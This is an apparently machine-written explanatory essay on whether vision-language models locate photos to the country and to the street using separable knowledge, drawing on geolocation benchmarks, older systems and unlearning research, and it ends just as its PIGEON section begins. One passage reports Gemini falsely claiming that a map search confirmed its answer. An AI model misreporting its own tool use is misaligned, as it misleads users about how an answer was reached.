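# Whether Country-Level and Street-Level Photo Geolocation Rely on Separable Knowledge

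## What separable knowledge means and how photo geolocation is scored

Photo geolocation is the task of working out where a photo was taken, using only its content. Computer-vision researchers have built dedicated systems for this since at least 2008. Vision-language models (VLMs), which take images and text as input and answer in text, can now do it too, although most had no special training for it. How precisely they can locate a photo depends heavily on the photo. Popular Science's *What to remove from photos before posting online* (2026) reports that three chatbots all recognised the Strand in London from a picture, but could identify only the country when shown a nearly empty road in Russia.

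Revealing a precise location is usually more dangerous than revealing a country. Naming the country can also do harm, for instance to a person in hiding abroad, but a stalker generally needs to know the street. Privacy International's *Nowhere to Hide?* (2026) lists covert surveillance, discriminatory policing and doxxing (publishing someone's private details, such as a home address) among the risks of geolocation, but acknowledges that investigative journalists may benefit from it. If precise geolocation is the main privacy danger, developers need to know whether they can restrict it without harming a model's general understanding of scenes.

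On one view, country-level and street-level geolocation can be separated with little loss, because models infer the country from general features such as climate and architecture but identify the street from remembered landmarks and particular places. The opposing view is that a single skill produces both answers at different resolutions, so an attack on one damages the other. Testing either view requires being clear about what the models do, how researchers score them, and what "separable" means.

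### What a model does with a photo

Phones often store GPS coordinates in a photo's metadata, so testers hide these and give the model only the picture and a written request. *Assessing the Geolocation Capabilities, Limitations and Societal Risks of Generative Vision-Language Models* by Grainge, Waheed and colleagues (2025) compared 25 models, asking each for a country, city, neighbourhood and exact location, along with a latitude, longitude and written rationale. Anthropic's *Measuring tactical intelligence targeting and conventional weapons capabilities of AI models* (2026) also ruled out tools and reverse image search, so the models could use only what they had learned in training. The best model placed 23.7% of 6,000 photos within 1 km of their true location.

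Im2GPS, an older system, compared a new photo with 6.5 million geotagged Flickr pictures and returned the location of the closest match, according to *PlaNet* (Weyand, Kostrikov and Philbin, 2016). Such a stored set of known locations or geotagged photos is called a retrieval gallery. PlaNet, another older system, divided the Earth's surface into 26,263 cells and trained a network to give each cell a probability, so it needed no gallery. A VLM working without tools has neither a gallery nor a fixed list of cells. Any knowledge it has of places is stored in its parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, along with everything else it has learned.

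### How researchers score a guess

Most scores start from the great-circle distance, the shortest path over the Earth's surface between the guessed point and the true one. Researchers choose a radius and report the share of photos for which the distance falls inside it:

accuracy at *r* km = (photos with an error of at most *r* km) ÷ (all photos)

The standard radii for reporting accuracy are 1 km (street), 25 km (city), 200 km (region), 750 km (country) and 2,500 km (continent). Weyand and colleagues used them in 2016, and *X Marks the Spot* (Wei, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) still uses all five.

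Suppose someone photographs a side street in Ghent, Belgium, and a model predicts coordinates in the middle of Lille, France, about 67 km away.

| Score | Condition for success | The Lille guess |
|---|---|---|
| Street | within 1 km | fails |
| City | within 25 km | fails |
| Region | within 200 km | succeeds |
| Country | within 750 km | succeeds |
| Continent | within 2,500 km | succeeds |
| Country accuracy | names the right country | fails |
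| Distance error | none; enters the median | 67 km |

A guess within 750 km of the true location counts as correct at "country level", even if it is in the wrong country. Belgium is less than 300 km across, so a 750 km radius around Ghent includes several of its neighbours. A guess of Sydney for a photo from Perth has the right country but is off by about 3,300 km, which is outside even the continental radius. Regional geolocation, the ability to place a photo in the right country or broad region, therefore has no single score. Researchers usually measure it at 750 km, at 200 km or by country name. Precise geolocation means placing a photo within about 1 km, which the literature calls street-level accuracy.

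Median error describes a set of guesses. Suppose the Lille guess is one of five, with errors of 0.4, 12, 67, 900 and 6,000 km. The median is 67 km, but the mean is nearly 1,400 km, mainly because of the 6,000 km error. If the best guess worsened from 0.4 km to 11 km, the median would stay the same, but accuracy at 1 km would drop from 20% to zero. A median in the tens or hundreds of kilometres is therefore weak evidence about precise geolocation.

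Some benchmarks award points instead. Epoch AI's *GeoBench* page describes a scheme modelled on GeoGuessr, an online game in which players locate Street View scenes on a map. A near-perfect guess earns 5,000 points, and the points decay exponentially with distance. *Where on Earth?* (Qian, Chen and colleagues, 2025) scores some written answers level by level, from country through province, city, county and town to street, and stops at the first wrong level. The Lille guess would earn nothing because it gets the country wrong. The paper's headline figure averages these scores with country accuracy on one set of images and accuracy at 1 km on another. This average is convenient for ranking models but of little use for testing whether two abilities are separable, because a gain in one can hide a loss in the other.

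The 1 km radius is much stricter than the 750 km radius, whose circle covers 562,500 times the area. Any guess within 1 km of the true location is also within 750 km of it, so accuracy at 750 km can never be lower than accuracy at 1 km on the same photos.

Street-view images are often confused with street-level accuracy. A street-view image is a photo that a mapping service took from a road, whereas street-level accuracy refers to the distance between the predicted and true locations. Grainge and colleagues use "street-level" for road images in one place and "street" for the 1 km radius in another, though the two are largely unrelated. In their tests, GPT-4.1 placed 61% of photos resembling social media posts within 1 km, but only 11.6% of street-view images within 100 km. In *Evaluating Precise Geolocation Inference Capabilities* (2025), many models had median errors of under 300 km on Google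 Street View images, a good result at the regional scale but far too imprecise to identify the street. Qian and colleagues test their road panoramas only by country, using multiple-choice questions with four options.

### General cues and place-specific knowledge

A general cue is a visible feature that many places in a region share, such as vegetation, building style or road markings. Place-specific knowledge is a stored association between something found in one place, such as a landmark, shop or street name, and its location. The prompt in *AI Sees Your Location, But With A Bias Toward The Wealthy World* (2025) directs a model to eleven kinds of evidence, including the sun's position, vegetation, licence plates, language and shops, which span much of the range between general cues and place-specific knowledge.

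Both kinds of evidence need memory, so the contrast between them is not one of reasoning against memory. To use a palm tree or a café as a clue, a model must have learned where palms grow or where that café stands. The difference is that the palm tree fits many more places than the café does.

A palm tree alone narrows the search very little, because palms grow on coasts and in parks and hotel gardens on several continents. A botanist who recognised the species might do better. The Chilean wine palm, for example, grows wild only in central Chile, though gardeners have planted it elsewhere. A national style of road sign, with its own colours and lettering, appears throughout one country and on few roads outside it. It may be enough to identify the country, but it doesn't help identify the street unless the sign also names a village. A café's name identifies one address if the name is unique,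 but a chain's name matches hundreds, so it is closer to a general cue.

Even a distinctive name may not identify where a photo was taken. One of Anthropic's test photos showed a pub called the "Stags Head" in Cape Town. Claude Mythos 5 located it correctly by combining its knowledge with other clues in the picture. Claude Opus 5 and Claude Sonnet 5 matched the name to a more famous pub in New Zealand and ended up answering Melbourne and Wellington. Landmarks are sometimes ambiguous too. Weyand and colleagues point out that a photo of the Rialto Bridge could come from Venice or from Las Vegas, which has a replica. The palm tree and the café are therefore ends of a range, and many real answers combine clues from several points along it.

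General cues can also be combined to narrow down a location. The language of a street sign and the side of the road on which cars drive may each fit many countries but together fit few. This has limits, at least for some scenes. A pine forest in Canada looks like one in Siberia, as Wei and colleagues observe, and examining the photo more closely may not help. Much of the dispute between the two views is about how close a model can get to a particular street by combining general cues.

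*GeoRouter* (2026) groups example photos by the size of the error. The photos its systems placed within 1 km typically show landmarks or well-known buildings. At 25 and 200 km, the scenes are more generic, such as local churches and rural buildings, and success depends more on architectural style and vegetation. This pattern fits the first view only loosely, because the photos are illustrative examples without counts, and a famous landmark would be easy to place whether or not the model stores precise and regional knowledge separately.

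### Three senses of "separable"

Two abilities may be separable in performance. The evidence for this is a dissociation, a result in which one ability differs between two systems or conditions while the other stays about the same. For example, if two models both name the right country for 80% of photos, but one places 20% of photos within 1 km of the true location and the other places 5%, their street-level and country-level geolocation dissociate.

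Country-level and street-level knowledge may be separable in a model's internal representations. This would be the case if the model's activations, the numbers it computes as it processes an image, held the information that identifies the street in a different place or form from the information that identifies the country.

Finally, a developer may be able to remove one ability without removing the other. This is the sense of separability that matters for a restriction built into the model itself, and neither of the other two senses guarantees it.

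Neuropsychologists infer the organisation of the brain from what patients can no longer do, so they have long argued about how much follows from a dissociation. *Methodological issues and controversies in research on cognitive disorders* (Damasceno, 2010) defines a single dissociation as a case in which a lesion disrupts one function and leaves another intact. Damasceno warns that the two tasks may still use the same operations, since one may simply be easier. A double dissociation adds a second lesion with the reverse effect. *Neuropsychological assessment methodology revisited* describes the textbook case, in which damage to Broca's area impairs speech production and damage to Wernicke's area impairs speech comprehension.

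Schmidt and Biafora (2023), in *A theory of visibility measures in the dissociation paradigm*, specify why a double dissociation is stronger evidence against a single source than a single dissociation is. They study visual awareness, but the reasoning also applies to geolocation. Suppose that country accuracy and street accuracy both depend on one quantity *s*, general geolocation skill, and that neither ever falls when *s* rises. Then no change in *s* can raise one and lower the other. If an experiment finds such opposite changes, which Schmidt and Biafora call a double dissociation, a single source of this kind cannot explain them. A single dissociation rules out much less. When *s* goes from good to very good, country accuracy may hardly change because it is already near its ceiling, while street accuracy rises steeply. Two models can therefore have similar country accuracy and very different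 accuracy at 1 km even if they differ only in general skill.

Even if country-level and street-level accuracy moved in opposite directions, that would not show how the model organizes its knowledge internally. *Systemic neuropsychology* cites work showing that double dissociations can arise in distributed networks that have no separable components in the strong, modular sense. Studying a model's internal organization therefore requires different experiments from those that measure its performance.

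Separability by removal can be one-way or two-way. Precise and regional geolocation are one-way separable if a developer can remove the precise ability and keep the regional one, whether or not the reverse holds. They are two-way separable if a developer can remove either and keep the other. Restricting precise geolocation requires only one-way separability, because nobody is asking for a model that can identify streets but not countries. Street-level knowledge can therefore depend on country-level knowledge, as long as country-level knowledge does not depend on it.

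This requirement is too weak on its own, because a useful restriction must also cause little loss in useful performance on other tasks. Blurring every image before the model receives it would presumably hurt precise geolocation first, because shop names and street signs would become illegible while palm trees stayed recognizable. Regional geolocation would survive fairly well. The blur would therefore count as a one-way removal, even though it would also take away unrelated abilities such as reading a menu.

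### Removing knowledge and withholding an answer

A developer who wants a model to stop naming streets can try to remove the knowledge, or leave it in and keep the model from revealing it. *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (Bogen, Cooper and colleagues, 2024) calls these aims targeted removal and targeted suppression, and its main criticism is that researchers and policymakers confuse them.

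Withholding changes the disclosure granularity, which is how precise a location the model states. For example, a model that could infer the café's address replies only "Belgium". Withholding might use a refusal or an output filter, and it works the same way whether the model remembered the café or deduced the street from many small clues. Bogen and colleagues stress that suppression is always imperfect, but its weaknesses do not depend on how the model stores what it knows about places.

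Removing a café from a retrieval gallery would be easy, because someone could find its entries and delete them. A trained model has no such entries. Unlearning means changing a trained model so that it no longer has some piece of knowledge but keeps the rest, and it has to work on parameters that nobody can read like a table. The standard of comparison is a new model trained from scratch on data that exclude the unwanted items, which is often prohibitively expensive for today's largest models. Even retraining doesn't guarantee what the model will output, because models generalise. A model that never saw a picture of the café might still place it from the tram lines, the house numbers and a half-legible street name.

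Bogen and colleagues add that removal in this strict sense applies to discrete pieces of training data and cannot target a pattern that a model has learned across many of them. If precise geolocation is mostly a large collection of remembered places, it at least resembles something that removal can target, one place at a time. If it is a skill that the model learned from millions of photos and can apply to streets it has never seen, a developer could delete many places and leave the skill intact.

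## The case that precise location comes from remembered places

The argument for remembered places starts from how much information a precise answer needs. Information is measured in bits, and each bit halves the number of possibilities. Learning which half of the world's land a photo comes from gives one bit, and ten bits narrow the location to about a thousandth of the land.

### Counting the bits

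Suppose a photo is equally likely to come from anywhere on land, which covers about 149 million square kilometres. A guess within *r* km of the true location narrows the search to a circle of area π*r*². The information it needs is the number of halvings that shrink all the land to that circle:

bits = log₂(149,000,000 ÷ π*r*²)

| Radius | Area of the circle (sq km) | Times this area fits into all land | Bits |
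|---|---|---|---|
| 2,500 km | 19.6 million | 7.6 | 2.9 |
| 750 km | 1.77 million | 84 | 6.4 |
| 200 km | 126,000 | 1,190 | 10.2 |
| 25 km | 1,960 | 76,000 | 16.2 |
| 1 km | 3.14 | 47 million | 25.5 |

Country-level accuracy takes 6.4 bits and street-level accuracy takes 25.5, a difference of about 19 bits. General cues are well suited to the first few bits, but a general cue by definition fits many places in a region, so it cannot tell them apart. Thousands of spots within 750 km of a photo may have the same trees, roofs and road markings. On this view, a model can identify the right spot only from a feature particular to it, and only if the model has stored where that feature is.

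These figures are too high for most real photos, because people take photos where they live and travel. Hays and Efros (2015), in *Large-Scale Image Geolocalization*, measured the effect on a collection of about 6.5 million geotagged photos. On average, 0.97% of the collection lay within 200 km of a test photo. If photos were spread evenly over land, the figure would be 0.084%. Locating a photo to within 200 km therefore takes about 6.7 bits rather than 10.2. Near London it takes only 4.4 bits, since 4.9% of the collection came from within 200 km of the city. For test photos from Libya, Colombia and Greenland it takes more than 13 bits, so clustering makes rarely photographed places harder to locate than they would be if photos were spread evenly.

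Hays and Efros also calculated how much one broad cue, the type of land, helps to locate a photo. They sorted the photos into nine types, such as city, forest and savanna, and imagined a system that always recognised the type and then guessed at random among photos of that type. Its chance of guessing within 200 km little more than doubled, from 0.97% to 2.09%, a gain of 1.1 bits. The language on a street sign would presumably help more.

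### Matching against stored photos

Early work in the field gives this view some support. *IM2GPS* (Hays and Efros, 2008) was the first attempt to geolocate photos from anywhere in the world using pictures from the internet. Hays and Efros collected Flickr photos that had both GPS coordinates and a place name among their tags, because people rarely add place names to photos that have little to do with the location, such as pictures of pets. They then reduced each photo to sets of numbers describing its overall look, including its colours, its textures, the angles of its straight lines and a miniature of 16 by 16 pixels. To locate a new photo, the program found the stored photo with the most similar numbers and returned its coordinates, without identifying objects or reasoning about countries.

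The closest match was within 200 km of the true location for 16% of the 237 test photos. Hays and Efros found that in 58% of these successes, the stored photo showed the same physical scene as the test photo. They later added features better suited to recognising individual buildings and a learning step that chose among geographical clusters of matches. These changes raised accuracy at 200 km to 31%. The chosen cluster contained a picture of the same scene in 58% of these successes too, although some of these test photos would probably have been located correctly without that picture.

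Many of the matched scenes were not landmarks in the usual sense. They included an aircraft in the Smithsonian, an Apple store in New York and a bridge in Portugal. The program also missed some famous sights. In a Carnegie Mellon (2008) press release, Hays said that he and Efros had designed it to recognise geographic areas more than specific objects, and it found the Sydney Opera House similar to a hotel in Mississippi. It relied on a memory of how places look, whether or not they are landmarks. Hays and Efros credited its advantage over people to "its large visual memory" and said that it rarely picked up on subtle cues in landscape or architecture.

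The results also depended on which places the collection covered. When Hays and Efros took one test photo from each of 955 regions around the world, accuracy at 200 km fell to 2.3%. A generic photo of Brazilian rainforest would match more photos from Hawaii or Thailand than from Brazil, because the collection had few pictures of the Brazilian forest.

The 58% is limited evidence about streets because it describes successes at 200 km and is based on only about 38 photos (16% of 237). The share was probably higher at 1 km, since a picture of a different scene would rarely come from the same square kilometre. More than half of the regional successes used a stored picture of the exact place, so deleting those pictures to remove precise geolocation would probably have reduced regional accuracy as well.

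### Sorting photos into cells

PlaNet, the system that divided the Earth into 26,263 cells, replaced the stored photos with a trained network. Weyand and colleagues built it in three steps:

1. They gathered 126 million photos with recorded locations and used 91 million of them for training.
2. They laid a few large cells over the globe and kept splitting each one into four until no cell held more than 10,000 photos. They dropped cells with fewer than 50 photos, which removed most oceans and the poles. Cells were therefore small in cities and large in the countryside.
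3. They trained the network to assign each training photo to its cell, and for a new photo they took the centre of the most probable cell as the answer.

This design can express doubt. A smaller version of PlaNet split its probability for a photo of a fjord between Norway and New Zealand.

It also limits precision. Choosing one of 26,263 equally likely cells conveys 14.7 bits, well short of 25.5. PlaNet always answers with the centre of a cell, so it could be right to within 1 km only for photos taken within a total area of at most about 82,500 square kilometres, less than 0.06% of all land. Yet it placed 8.4% of the Im2GPS test photos within 1 km. It could do this only because its small cells were in places that people had already photographed heavily.

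Weyand and colleagues argued instead that PlaNet combined many visible cues, and they showed it locating landscapes, typical buildings and even some plants and animals. The network had about 97 million parameters, roughly one per training photo, so it could not have kept a detailed copy of each. Still, it placed 8.4% of test photos within 1 km, against 2.5% for the improved version of Im2GPS, and 53.6% within 750 km, against 35.4%. PlaNet had 14 times as much training data, but the result shows that a system could improve precise geolocation without a gallery of photos to search.

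### Which method wins at which distance

In *Revisiting IM2GPS in the Deep Learning Era*, Vo, Jacobs and Hays (2017) compared classification with matching, using one network design and the Im2GPS photos. They trained classifiers with 10 to 7,011 cells. For matching, they used a trained network to turn each photo into a list of 512 numbers, then looked for the stored photos with the most similar lists.

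Simple matching against a gallery of photos did better than classifiers with coarse cells at street and city level, but worse at country and continent level. Vo and colleagues explained that a classifier can learn the general character of each region but lacks the capacity to remember every scene, whereas a gallery stores them all. This is the clearest historical support for the idea that identifying a country relies on general knowledge and identifying a street relies on memory.

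Only the classifiers with roughly 360 to 1,060 cells beat matching at country level. Matching beat the 7,011-cell classifier, the one most like PlaNet, at every distance. The table gives the percentage of the 237 Im2GPS test photos that each method placed within each radius.

| Method | 1 km | 25 km | 200 km | 750 km | 2,500 km |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier with 7,011 cells | 6.8 | 21.9 | 34.6 | 49.4 | 63.7 |
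| Matching, narrow smoothing | 13.1 | 36.3 | 44.3 | 56.1 | 70.0 |
| Matching, wide smoothing | 10.6 | 24.9 | 35.4 | 59.5 | 75.9 |

The last two rows differ only in how the program turned its matches into an answer. It took the 100 most similar photos, spread each one's location into a bump on the map, and chose the point where the bumps' combined height was greatest. One excellent match can decide the answer when the bumps are narrow, while wide bumps tend to favor a region with many fairly good matches.

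Widening the bumps, with the same network and gallery, lowered accuracy at 1, 25 and 200 km and raised it at 750 and 2,500 km. The changes at 1 km and 750 km are only about six and eight photos, so they should be treated with caution, but the drop at 25 km is much larger. A trade-off between street-level and country-level accuracy can therefore arise from how a system uses its knowledge, even if it doesn't store the two kinds of knowledge separately.

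The capacity explanation has a weakness too, because a classifier that answers with the centre of a large cell will miss the street even if it recognises the place perfectly. *CPlaNet* (2018) describes a classifier that overlaid several coarse maps, so that their boundaries divided the world into much smaller regions. This classifier improved accuracy most at fine scales and needed no gallery. Some of what looked like poor memory in earlier classifiers was probably caused by the size of their cells.

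Later researchers often described early systems as dependent on landmarks. *From Pixels to Places* (2025) reports that they did poorly where no distinctive landmark was visible, and *PIGEON* (Haas, Skreta and colleagues, 2023) claims that earlier success was confined to landmark images. It is uncertain whether VLMs share this dependence. A VLM has no gallery, but it may be able to memorize far more than PlaNet could. The openly available Qwen2.5-VL-72B, for example, has about 72 billion parameters, some 740 times as many as PlaNet.

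### What OpenAI said about GPT-4V

OpenAI's *GPT-4V(ision) System Card* (2023), a report on safety testing of a GPT-4 model that accepts images, called geolocation a privacy concern. It also said that the model could identify nothing more specific than a city "in most cases", which made it less likely that someone could find a person's precise location with the model alone.

Alan Ritter of Georgia Tech said OpenAI had claimed the model was not good at geolocation beyond recognising a city or a famous monument, but his team had found otherwise (Georgia Tech, 2026). Ritter's paraphrase is a little stronger than OpenAI's passage on geolocation, which mentions cities but not monuments and acknowledges the privacy problem.

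His team had tested GPT-4V two years earlier in *Granular Privacy Control for Geolocation with Vision Language Models* (Mendes, Chen and colleagues, 2024). They gave it the Im2GPS test photos and prompted it to work from broad locations down to narrow ones. It placed 24% of the photos within 1 km of the correct location, more than specialised geolocation systems did, and its median error was 13 km. OpenAI's statement was literally true, because the model missed the street for 76% of the photos, but it was misleading as reassurance about privacy, because a model that can place about one photo in four within 1 km can do a lot of harm.

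Hays and Efros estimated that 5 to 7% of these test photos show readily recognisable landmarks, and that a very knowledgeable person might recognise the exact scene in 10%. Famous places therefore cannot account for all of the 24%. Text cannot either, since Mendes and colleagues' text-detection software found writing in only 19% of the photos. Famous places and text together could, at least arithmetically, account for all of it. GPT-4V clearly did more than recognise monuments, but its successes may still have come from remembered places, including obscure ones. To find out, researchers have to test models on places missing from their training data.

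Mendes and colleagues say that a photo with a unique, recognisable landmark is easy to locate and that one without is usually very hard, which fits the view that precise location comes from remembered places. But they were describing ordinary photos with little text. For their own benchmark, they chose everyday scenes with signs and posters to test whether a model could combine several vague clues.

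### Can general cues and signs supply the missing bits?

One objection to the information argument is that a model could combine several cues instead of recognizing a landmark. A cue that rules out 90% of the remaining land provides 3.3 bits, so six such cues would provide about 20 bits, enough to narrow the location from a country to a street.

This works only if the cues are independent. A Spanish licence plate adds little to a photo that already contains Spanish road markings, because both point to the same country. Radu Casapu, the reigning world champion of GeoGuessr, worked through one photo for Georgia Tech. A white house with a red roof suggested Spain or Portugal. Trees resembling eucalyptus narrowed this to northern Portugal or Galicia, a region in north-western Spain. Wide, flat signposts, common in Spain but not in Portugal, then pointed to Galicia. If each clue were certain,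 the search would have narrowed roughly as follows.

| After this clue | Area left (sq km) | Bits gained so far | Bits still needed for 1 km |
|---|---|---|---|
| House | 598,000 | 8.0 | 17.5 |
| Trees | 51,000 | 11.5 | 14.0 |
| Signposts | 29,600 | 12.3 | 13.2 |

Casapu correctly identified the region as Galicia, but about 9,400 areas of the size needed for a street-level answer would fit inside it. Another road feature that indicates Spain would not narrow the location further, because all of Galicia is in Spain. He would need to recognize a feature that varies within Galicia and know where it occurs.

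Experts can sometimes narrow a location further. In *GeoRC*, Talreja, Diao and colleagues (2026) collected written explanations from Casapu and two other top players. In one, the mix of wooden and concrete electricity poles suggested Argentina, and a chalet-style house and dry vegetation pointed to the mountains of Córdoba. The player then proposed Provincial Route 1 in San Luis because the angles of the road and a nearby ridge fitted the map. The player used no landmark or place name. This is about the best case for intersecting cues, but the last step depended on place-specific knowledge of how the road runs beside the ridge, even if that knowledge came from a map rather than from a memory of the scene. The player also offered the road only as one that fitted well, and even a correct road may be many kilometres long. If it ran for 100 km, finding the right 2 km stretch would take another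 5.6 bits of information.

VLMs write similar explanations, but these are poor evidence of how the models reached their answers. Talreja and colleagues found that the explanations often include details that are not in the photo. Hays, a co-author, believes that the models first recognise a location implicitly and then look for evidence to support it. So a model that lists bollards and trees may not have combined those clues to reach its answer. Hays's account doesn't show that the model remembered the exact place either, because the model could equally have recognised the general look of a country.

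Legible signs are a stronger reply. Six letters from the 33-letter Ukrainian alphabet can form about 1.3 billion combinations, or 30 bits, more than enough to label every square kilometre of land uniquely. Real names use only a small fraction of these combinations and often repeat, but a single uncommon name can still supply most of the 25.5 bits.

Text in a photo can pinpoint its location only if the model has learned which place the text refers to. One photo in Mendes and colleagues' benchmark shows a lamp with the words "Schlappeseppel Brau" and "seit 1631". Anyone who reads German can tell that this refers to a brewery and a founding date, but placing the photo at the Schlappeseppel brewery restaurant in Aschaffenburg requires a stored link between the name and the town. In an example from Hays's Georgia Tech lecture *Geolocation*, Google's VLM Gemini 2.5 Pro made out the letters "ЗОЛОТО"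 on a blurry bus stop and proposed the nearby town of Zolotonosha, in central Ukraine. The letters spell the word for gold and are a useful clue only if the model has learned that the town exists. Gemini's explanation also included a claim that a map search had confirmed the spot, but Talreja and colleagues list false claims of tool use among the common errors in these explanations.

When a photo includes a sign, a model therefore needs to remember the place's name rather than its appearance. This complicates removal, because a model could lose every picture it had learned of Aschaffenburg and still locate the restaurant from text about breweries. Remembering names is also more efficient, since one name works for photos taken from any angle and in any season.

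Some local knowledge covers many places at once. In Manhattan, where most streets and avenues have numbers, a person who knows the layout can locate thousands of corners from their signs, including corners they have never visited or seen in a picture. Kilometre posts let a person do the same along a motorway. The information argument shows that a model needs local knowledge to find the street, but that knowledge could be a rule about a whole city. A developer could not remove such a rule one corner at a time.

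## The case that precise and regional location come from one skill

The information argument depends on a sharp distinction between general cues and place-specific knowledge. On the opposing view, no such distinction exists, because visual cues can indicate areas of any size. A style of road sign may be found across a country, a type of electricity pole across a province, a kind of roof slate in a few valleys, and a pattern of paving in a single district. A model that has learned which features go with which areas can keep narrowing the search in the same way until the photo has no more clues, which happens at the country level for many photos and at the street level for some.

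If precise and regional location come from one skill, precise geolocation is hard because clues to a precise location are rare and take more training to learn. A landmark is the extreme case, a clue found in only one place. A developer trying to remove street-level knowledge would have no natural place to stop, since the features that identify a district also help identify the city.

### The same clues at every level

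Radu Casapu, the 2025 GeoGuessr world champion, went through the first few steps of this process with the road in Galicia. He identified the country from the signposts and the region from the trees. That region straddled the border, so he needed both clues.

Casapu told Georgia Tech that he usually starts with infrastructure, such as roads and electricity poles, and turns to vegetation, landscape and architecture once he has the country. "It's a top-down approach," he said. In the Galicia photo, though, he turned to infrastructure last, after architecture and vegetation. He also said that infrastructure can be specific to a country, a region or a province. So no kind of clue belongs to only one level, which the one-skill view requires. But he placed the photo only to a region, which provides about half the bits of information needed to identify a street. The expert explanations that Talreja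 and colleagues collected also typically run from coarse to fine and end at a country or region.

Debre's win is another argument for the view. In the deciding game he saw a dirt track between a marsh and a fishing pond, with almost nothing to show where in the former Soviet area it was. He guessed the middle of Belarus, which is not part of the game because Google's cars have hardly been able to enter the country. But Belarus lies between Ukraine and the Baltic states, so the guess could not be very far off if the track was in any of those countries. His opponent guessed further away, and Debre won the round.

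Debre presumably knew that he was naming the wrong country, but the game scores guesses by distance. If it had scored them by country, he would have chosen differently on the same evidence. On the one-skill view, a model likewise uses a single probability distribution over the map to name both the country and the street. It can name the street only if the distribution has a narrow peak, while a broad peak is enough to name the country.

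Liu, Ding and colleagues (2024), in *Image-Based Geolocation Using Large Vision-Language Models*, tried to make a model narrow the search as expert players do. They found that existing VLMs relied largely on knowledge of landmarks and used landscape, weather and vegetation less than experts do. That supports the remembered-places view, at least for the models of 2024. They then trained a VLM on photos with their key objects picked out and prompted it to guess step by step. It averaged 4,550.5 points in GeoGuessr, while people averaged 4,120.3.

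The gain came from the new training and the new prompt together, so it is weak evidence that the steps themselves helped. It is even weaker evidence about street-level accuracy, because a system can score well without it. PIGEON, which Haas and colleagues built in 2023, averaged 4,525 points on its own test photos but placed only about 5% of them within 1 km.

### Coarse maps and fine maps

Some dedicated systems are built to narrow from large areas to small ones. In *Geolocation Estimation of Photos using a Hierarchical Model and Scene Classification*, Müller-Budack, Pustu-Iren and Ewerth (2018) divided the world into 3,298 large cells, then 7,202 medium cells, then 12,893 small cells. Each small cell lay inside one medium cell, and each medium cell inside one large cell. They trained a single network on 4.7 million Flickr photos to give probabilities for the cells at all three sizes, then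 multiplied each small cell's probability by those of the medium and large cells containing it.

Suppose the fine map gives a cell in Mexico a probability of 0.12 and a cell in Morocco 0.10. On its own it would choose Mexico. If the medium and coarse maps give the areas around the Mexican cell 0.05 and 0.04, and those around the Moroccan cell 0.20 and 0.25, the products are:

Mexico: 0.12 × 0.05 × 0.04 = 0.00024

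Morocco: 0.10 × 0.20 × 0.25 = 0.005

Morocco now leads by a factor of about 20. Something like this happened with a real photo taken in Fez. The fine map alone was off by 5,305 km, the medium map by 172 km and the coarse map by 1,366 km, but the combined answer was off by only 50 km. The coarse map missed even the 750 km radius, so the coarse and finer maps helped correct each other.

The average effect was much smaller. On a test set of 2,997 photos, a network with only the fine map placed 46.7% within 750 km, and the version with three maps placed 49.2%. Both placed 9.7% within 1 km. The coarse maps prevented some large errors but did not raise street-level accuracy, which does not fit the one-skill view well. If finding a street were the last stage of a gradual narrowing, improving the earlier stages should help the network find more streets. The most likely explanation is that the network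 was already confident about the photos it could place within 1 km. The size of the cells may also have hidden some improvement.

Another of their comparisons supports the one-skill view better. Using the same photos and the same map, they replaced an older network design with a stronger one. Accuracy within 1 km rose from 4.8% to 8.3%, and accuracy within 750 km rose from 34.5% to 48.8%. Improvement at both distances fits a single skill, but it would also fit two stores of knowledge that both depend on good vision.

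They also changed how the older network turned a cell into coordinates, using the average location of the cell's training photos instead of its geographical centre. Accuracy at 1 km rose from 4.2% to 4.8%, while accuracy at 750 km barely moved, from 34.4% to 34.5%. What the network had learned was the same in both cases, so this small dissociation came only from the method of choosing an answer, as with the smoothing that Vo and colleagues varied.

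The results by scene type are the hardest to reconcile with the one-skill view. The table gives the percentage of photos that the three-map network placed within each radius.

| Kind of photo | Number | 1 km | 750 km |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indoor | 545 | 7.9 | 26.2 |
| Natural | 845 | 3.3 | 46.3 |
| Urban | 1,607 | 13.8 | 58.4 |

The network identified the correct street more than twice as often for indoor photos as for natural ones, but the correct country only a little over half as often. The numbers are large enough that chance is an unlikely explanation. Indoor photos were easier to place at street level but harder at country level, which could not happen if all photos ranged from easy to hard on a single scale.

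A defender of the one-skill view can reply that the photos differ in what they show. A museum hall may be unique and contain no trace of the climate, while a beach photo shows the climate but nothing that identifies the particular beach. This is probably right, so the result does not prove that the network stores two kinds of knowledge. But accepting this reply means giving up part of the view's strongest form, in which the same kinds of evidence are useful at every level.

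### Should each level have its own features?

In *Where We Are and What We're Looking At*, Clark, Kerrigan and colleagues (2023) started from the opposite assumption. They argued that a network should look for different features to find the country than to find the city, as a lost person would. They used seven maps, each divided into between 684 and 21,673 cells, and gave each map its own "queries", which are learned lists of numbers that the network uses to extract information from the picture. Each query is for one map and one type of scene.

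The queries passed through eight layers of processing. When all levels shared every layer, the queries for different levels became very similar. Clark and colleagues therefore gave each level its own parameters in the last few layers, where the levels exchanged no information. They then used 25,600 Flickr photos to test how much separation worked best.

| Separated layers (of 8) | 1 km | 750 km |
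|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.7% | 49.2% |
| 2 | 10.1% | 49.6% |
| 4 | 9.9% | 49.0% |
| 6 | 8.7% | 48.6% |

Separating two layers brought what Clark and colleagues call "marginal returns", and separating six made the network worse than separating none. The network therefore worked better when most of the processing was shared. This favours the one-skill view, as does the queries' tendency to become alike. However, Clark and colleagues show a photo of a sports field in which the queries for different levels attend to different parts of the image. One photo is weak evidence, and a network may attend to different parts of an image while using much the same knowledge.

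Separating six layers also reduced accuracy unevenly, by about a tenth at 1 km and about a hundredth at 750 km, in relative terms. Street-level answers seem to have benefited more from sharing layers with the coarse levels than country-level answers did from sharing layers with the fine ones. This is only a hint, because both figures come from the same combined answer and a one-point drop is a larger share of a low accuracy than of a high one.

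*GeoCLIP* (2023) shows a similar progression in a system that encodes locations at several resolutions. With one resolution, its predictions cover a broad area, and adding finer ones narrows them. A system can therefore locate photos by progressively narrowing the area, but this result doesn't show whether the finer resolutions encode anything more than a list of places.

### PIGEON

PIGEON shared more knowledge between levels than Clark's network did, but its last step looked up stored places. It is now mainly of historical interest, since Talreja and colleagues judge that VLMs with no special training roughly match dedicated systems. Its design is still useful here because Haas and colleagues measured what each part contributed.

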